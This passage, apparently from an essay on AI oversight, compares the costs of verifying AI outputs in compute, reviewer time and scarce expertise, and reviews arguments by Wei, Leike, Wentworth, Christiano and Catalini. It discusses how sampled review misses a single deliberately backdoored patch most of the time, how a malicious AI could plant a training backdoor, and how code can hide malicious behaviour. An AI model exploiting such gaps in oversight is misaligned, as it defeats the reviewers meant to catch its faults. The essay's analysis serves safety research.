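| Debate, groups of lay judges with a weighted vote | Carro and colleagues | 54.2% | 34.7% |
| Debate, claims about COVID-19 | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 36.8% | 29.9% |
| One tutor checks for a class | Dang and Nguyen | Not measured | Not measured |

The best-supported substitute for a specialist is the AI fact-checker, with people handling the cases where it is unsure. Whether it can replace a specialist depends on the error rate the task allows. These lay raters and their AI are accurate enough for sentences like Gemini's if one wrong label in ten is acceptable, but no method in the table comes close to one in a hundred. None of these studies tested work as specialised as judging an attack on an encryption standard.

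## How does the choice of cost measure change conclusions about oversight?

A team overseeing AI systems rarely lacks every resource it needs to check answers. It may have plenty of compute but few reviewers, or many reviewers but only one cryptographer. The same answer can therefore be easy for one team to check and infeasible for another.

### The same claims in different units

The figures below are orders of magnitude for the resources needed to check one answer, excluding setup. Researchers measured the compute for the two mathematical proofs, but the other figures are mostly illustrative and depend on assumed reading and working speeds. A person "with tools" has a computer and trusts the programs on it.

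| Claim under check | Compute | Person working alone | Person with tools | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 500-digit numbers multiply to N | Under a microsecond | 200 hours | 1 minute | Anyone who knows arithmetic |
| A four-week roster for 60 nurses obeys its rules | Under a millisecond | 4 to 5 hours | Under a minute | Anyone, once somebody has coded the rules |
| Any split of 1 to 7,825 into two parts leaves a Pythagorean triple in one of them | 16,000 CPU-hours | Hundreds of thousands of years | 1 hour | Someone who reads C and understands certificates |
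| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 37 thread-hours | Over 29,000 hours | 4 hours | A number theorist who reads Lean |
| A patch passes its tests | 5 minutes | Not practical | Seconds | Anyone who can run a command |
| A maintainer should merge the patch | Little | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | The project's maintainers |
| A summary of a 100,000-word book is faithful and complete | Minutes, at an unknown error rate | 7 hours | 7 hours | A careful reader, or a professional if the text is a contract |
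| A crash is a security vulnerability | 1 minute to reproduce it | Not practical | 2 hours | A security specialist |
| A picture is what the person wanted | No program can settle it | Seconds | Seconds | That person |

The factors take the least compute to check, followed by the roster, and the Pythagorean proof takes among the most. The picture ranks last because no amount of computing can determine what somebody had in mind. When the measure is the time a person with tools needs, the picture is the quickest to check and the book summary is the slowest.

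The ranking of the two mathematical proofs also reverses between compute and human time. Checking the Pythagorean proof takes about 400 times as much compute as checking the Riemann proof but only a quarter of the human time, because 19 lines of C are easier to read than a definition of the zeta function.

Ranking the tasks by the expertise needed to check them gives another order. The book summary takes longest to check, but almost any patient adult can do it if the book is a novel. Deciding whether to merge a patch takes half an hour, but perhaps five people in the world know the project well enough to do it. If the measure is how many people qualify, the picture is hardest to check, because only one person does.

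The tools available to the checker can matter as much as the unit of cost. Without a computer, a person takes about 30 times as long to check the factors as to check the summary, but with a computer, the summary takes about 400 times as long as the factors.

### How many outputs can a team check?

Suppose a check uses several resources and none can replace another. The team can then check only as many outputs as the scarcest resource allows:

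outputs checked per day = the smallest value of (daily budget / cost per output) among the resources the check needs

A hypothetical team receives 1,000 outputs a day and has 100 machine-hours and 80 reviewer-hours (ten people working eight hours each) to check them. If the outputs are patches, the machines can test 1,200 a day at five minutes each, which is enough for all of them, but the reviewers can read only 160. If the outputs are summaries of 100,000-word documents, a model judge could check 3,000 a day at two machine-minutes each. The reviewers can check 12 a day if they spend 400 minutes reading each document, or 120 if they only compare the summaries with the cited passages.

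We now add one specialist who is available eight hours a day. We assume one patch in ten touches security-sensitive code and needs an hour of the specialist's time, an average of six minutes per patch. We also assume the summaries are of long contracts, and that the specialist for these is a lawyer who spends half an hour on each summary looking for missing clauses. A dash means the check doesn't use the resource.

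| Outputs and check | Machines allow | Reviewers allow | Specialist allows | Checked out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, multiplied by computer | Billions | 4,800 | – | 1,000 |
| Patches, tests only | 1,200 | – | – | 1,000 |
| Patches, tests and review | 1,200 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Summaries, model judge only | 3,000 | – | – | 1,000 |
| Summaries, citations and lawyer | – | 120 | 16 | 16 |
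| Summaries, full reading and lawyer | – | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Crashes, assessed as vulnerabilities | 6,000 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Proofs as long as the Riemann proof | 214 | – | 2 | 2 |

The same team could report both "we check every patch" and "we check 8% of patches" if the two reports describe different claims.

The table also shows where extra resources would be wasted. When people read the contracts in full, the readers limit the total, so adding a second lawyer would not raise it. Switching to citations multiplies the readers' capacity by ten but raises the total only from 12 to 16, because the lawyer then becomes the limit. Buying more machines would not raise the total in any row where people take part.

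In each row, the whole budget goes to one kind of output, but a team that handles several kinds has to divide it. For example, reviewing 100 patches takes 50 reviewer-hours, and the remaining 30 are enough to check the citations in 45 summaries.

Low coverage matters more for finding a rare backdoor than for estimating overall quality. A team that reviews 160 of the 1,000 patches at random can estimate the share worth merging to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the AI system is getting much better or worse. But if exactly one patch contains a deliberate backdoor, there is an 84% chance that no one reviews it.

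### Training, review and sign-off

The check used in automatic training has to run cheaply and must very rarely accept a bad answer. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidate answers, keeps those a checker accepts and retrains on them. When few good answers turn up twice in a round, the following holds approximately:

bad answers kept per new good answer = (false-acceptance rate × share of candidates that are bad) / (acceptance rate for good answers × share of candidates that are good and new)

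Suppose half of all candidates are bad, and the checker passes 1% of bad answers and 90% of good ones. Early on, 20% of candidates are good and new, so the system keeps one bad answer for every 36 new good ones. Later, it has found most of the easy answers and mostly repeats them, so only 0.1% of candidates are good and new. It now keeps more than five bad answers for each new good one, even though the checker is as accurate as before. The false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.02% to keep bad answers to a tenth of what the system adds.

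False rejections do less damage than false acceptances because the system may produce the good answer again. An accepted bad answer stays in the collection, and retraining can make the system produce more like it. Lean's kernel suits this kind of training because it almost never accepts an invalid proof. Unit tests are nearly as convenient but much less reliable when the aim is code that maintainers would merge.

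When people review finished outputs, they look at each one once or not at all, so minutes of attention are the natural measure. A modest error rate may be tolerable if somebody can correct mistakes later. High-stakes decisions, such as whether a bank should replace its encryption, are rare enough that neither compute nor hours need be scarce, so the important questions are whether anyone qualified is available to decide and whether that person's error rate is low enough.

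### What verifier's law measures

Wei's verifier's law says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
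- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's conditions describe a check that a computer can run during training. They don't measure how much expertise a person would need to do the same check. In one of Wei's examples, a layperson can quickly tell whether a website works but cannot test a million websites at once. Checking a website therefore takes little human time, but it fails Wei's conditions until somebody writes a program to do it.

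Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the past decade's popular benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But benchmarks that don't meet those conditions have trouble becoming popular, as Wei also notes, so this record shows little about how AI does on tasks that are hard to verify. Wei's other example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

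The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are stronger support, because mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to prove several of those theorems. The proofs also suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary, because the final check of the Riemann proof took far longer than a few seconds and a kernel only accepts or rejects a proof.

The AI researcher Karpathy similarly argues that AI automates what people can verify. His examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and time spent watching videos. A program can measure viewing time almost perfectly, but the total doesn't show whether viewers were glad they watched. The law therefore predicts what AI will become good at, but it doesn't guarantee that people can tell whether the results are good for them.

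### Leike's principle counts hours

Leike holds that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains, and his best numerical example is in human time. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. The ratio of generation time to checking time, r, is therefore about 83. Separate committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers.

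The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The committees are also deciding whether the conference should accept a paper, which is easier than deciding whether the paper is right. Reviewing a paper takes far fewer hours than writing one, but it needs about the same expertise, since most reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves.

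Leike names several exceptions. A person can sign their name in a second, but someone else may struggle to tell whether the signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them, and he says low-quality products often flood such markets. Code is harder to check if reviewers are afraid to run it, and rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A malicious AI system might plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the backdoor no matter how many hours they had.

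His main interest is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He wants AI to do much of this research while people evaluate it. He argues that if evaluating this research were as hard as producing it, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it separately. This is a good reason to hope that people can evaluate some of the work, but not all of it. A later talk, *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, points out that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

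Even if Leike is right that the ratio is favourable, people could still be unable to keep up, and most papers could go unread. If AI produced 1,000 papers a day and each needed 12 hours of review, reviewing them all would take 1,500 qualified people working eight-hour days.

### Wentworth and Christiano

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that verification is easier than generation. One of his arguments uses the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

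Paul Christiano, who ran the human debate experiments with Barnes, replies that a customer who can't check a piece of work can ask for one that is easier to check. For example, a customer might want a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one, and the maker can easily build one of twelve inches. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

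This means accepting more false rejections to avoid false acceptances. It works only if the supplier can produce an answer that is clearly good and the customer notices when an answer is unclear. Wentworth objects that an adversary would look for bad answers that seem clearly good.

Christiano responded that someone else, possibly another AI system, can point out the flaw, and that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and he thought a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody explained it. Wentworth answered that people would usually not notice the cases where this fails, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano proposed searching for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only someone with a lot of training could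 judge.

This part of the dispute is about facts, and Christiano's proposal includes units for measuring them. The evidence since then is mixed. Anyone can rerun an input that crashes a program, which supports him, but deciding whether the crash is a vulnerability takes specialist knowledge, as with the reports sent to curl. The obfuscated arguments from Christiano's own experiments with Barnes are a harder case, because neither debater could find the flaw.

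In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth also expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to miss problems in it, because they won't know what to pay attention to. He compares them to people buying household goods. If he researched his keyboard, desk or refrigerator in depth, he writes, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed, and fixing these faults would be worth the extra price to him. But buyers don't know to look for the faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

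A reader replying to the essay points out that anyone who puts in enough effort can find faults in any product, and that what matters is how much effort it takes. A buyer can put in only a little, and needs only a product that improves their life. The reader also says that when they looked into popular products, they mostly found good features they hadn't known about.

Leike uses consumer products as evidence that evaluation is easier than generation, and Wentworth uses them as evidence against it. Both can be right about the same phone, because Leike has in mind qualities that buyers can compare in an hour, such as battery life, while Wentworth has in mind qualities that buyers would need expertise even to ask about.

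They also make different kinds of claim. "Easier than generation" compares checking with producing, while "easy" depends on the checker's resources. A buyer who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator still finds it far easier to judge one than to build one, so Wentworth's examples don't refute the comparison. But the comparison doesn't show that the buyer will find the fault.

The remaining factual question is how often serious flaws escape everyone who looks, including people with AI help. Wentworth accepts that researching many products in depth would test his view, but says it would be very costly. A hidden fault in a chair gives someone a sore neck, but one in a method for training AI systems could spread to every system trained with it, so even a low rate of such faults might be too high.

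### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same concern to the whole economy. In their theoretical model, computing makes it ever cheaper for AI to carry out tasks, but the supply of people who can verify the results grows slowly. The cost of verifying a task is:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

Feedback delay is the time until the result shows whether the work was good. It can be milliseconds for a compiler error or years for an investment in a new company. The model includes the whole delay in the cost of verification, even if the review takes only an hour, because the person who signs off is responsible for the outcome until it is known. AI can safely take over a task if it does the work for less than a person's wage and verification costs less than B, the most anyone will pay for it.

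More experienced reviewers work faster but charge more per hour. Suppose one reviewer has 5 years' experience and earns $50 an hour, while another has 20 years' experience, earns $300 an hour and finishes the same task in a quarter of the time. The second reviewer costs 50% more per task. If the firm's budget for the task falls between the two prices, it won't hire the more experienced reviewer, no matter how much better that person would be at spotting a rare failure.

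The formula combines expertise, human time and waiting into one price, which makes it useful for studying incentives. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will pay for experts where failures are expensive for the firm, as in health care or finance, and will skip the check where other people bear the harm. Stricter liability would raise B but would not immediately produce more experts. In the model, the number of experts may even fall, because people gain experience by doing routine work, and when AI takes over that work, fewer of them learn enough to verify it.

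The model may overstate how scarce verification is and how easily time can replace experience. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once it becomes measurable, as when a program passes a unit test. Verification therefore covers only what machines can't yet measure, which makes it scarce partly by definition. The formula also lets time replace experience at a fixed rate, so someone with a tenth of the experience needs ten times as long. Non-specialists' poor results on *GPQA* suggest that for some questions, no practical amount of extra time makes up for a lack of experience.

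The model also allows AI to verify AI. This lowers the measured cost of verification, so the share of work that appears verified can stay stable. But if the two AI systems make the same mistakes, more errors get through than you would expect from that share. In the invented team, the model judge checks all 1,000 summaries, but nobody can tell from that number how many bad ones it passed.

### Can we convert everything to money?

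Money is a reasonable common unit when a team can hire more of whatever it lacks. Suppose a machine-hour costs $1 and a reviewer-hour $100. Testing and reviewing a patch then costs $50.08, nearly all of it for the reviewer. The team's 100 machine-hours and 80 reviewer-hours cost $8,100, which would pay for about 162 patches a day, almost the same as the 160 from the capacity rule. Avestimehr and colleagues make a similar calculation, dividing a single budget by the combined cost of generating and checking a candidate.

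This agreement ends once the specialist is included. At $300 an hour, the specialist adds $2,400 to the daily budget and $30 to the average cost of checking a patch. The money calculation now gives $10,500 / $80.08, or about 131 patches a day, but the team can check only 80 because 131 would take 13 specialist-hours and the team has eight. Dividing by the total price assumes that money saved on idle reviewers can buy the other five hours, which is impossible if every other specialist is already busy.

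Buyers may also be unable to recognise the experts they need. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth imagines a billionaire who wants a cure for cancer in five years. Even if somebody knew how to turn a billion dollars into a cure, the billionaire could not distinguish that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know. Credentials and past results help in established fields, where earlier experts have judged the newer ones, but they help less with a kind of AI system that nobody has evaluated before.

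Money also can't shorten a wait such as the two years before interval cancers appear. An insurer could price the risk that a new screening procedure misses more cancers, and a hospital could pay that price, but neither would then know whether the procedure does.

### Expensive or undefined

In all these cases the claim has a definite meaning, so someone with enough resources could in principle settle it, but other claims have no definite meaning. According to *benchmarking real work*, a task can be hard to evaluate because its goal is unclear, or because checking is hard even when the goal is clear. People often call both kinds "hard to verify", but the two need different remedies.

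| What prevents the check | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It takes too much computing | A 200-terabyte impossibility proof | Faster checkers, or solvers that supply hints |
| It takes too many minutes | A summary of a long book | More readers, or cited passages |
| Too few people qualify | Whether a crash is a vulnerability | Training, which takes years |
| The evidence doesn't exist yet | Whether a screening procedure misses more cancers | Waiting |
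| Nobody collected the evidence | Which of 100 workers caused a product to fail | Testing each part before assembly |
| Nobody has decided what counts as success | Whether a roster is fair | A decision by the people affected |

Wentworth gives the example of a product with 100 parts, all of which have to work. The product fails at launch, and a worker who made one of the parts can't tell, even afterwards, whether that part was at fault. Finding out would be a large project of its own.

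Wentworth also asks how he could check which refrigerator is best for him according to his long-term values. He says he could not write a test for a computer to run, even with a perfect simulation of himself, because what he values differs from both what he says he wants and what he chooses. Some people replied that this doesn't show how hard verification is, because the question isn't yet a well-defined problem. That objection is fair for computational complexity but less reassuring for oversight, because people will give AI systems many poorly defined tasks like this one.

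A single request can combine several difficulties. Wentworth describes receiving C code from a contractor and wanting to know that it does what he wants and has no security holes. In 2024 he thought that writing a formal specification would take at least as much work as writing the code. Language models have since greatly reduced the work of proving that code meets a specification, and they can draft the specification too. But he would still have to decide what he wanted and tell whether the draft captured it.

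Once people define a criterion, such as what makes the nurses' roster fair, a computer may be able to check it easily. But the computer will keep applying their definition until they change it, even if they come to dislike the results.
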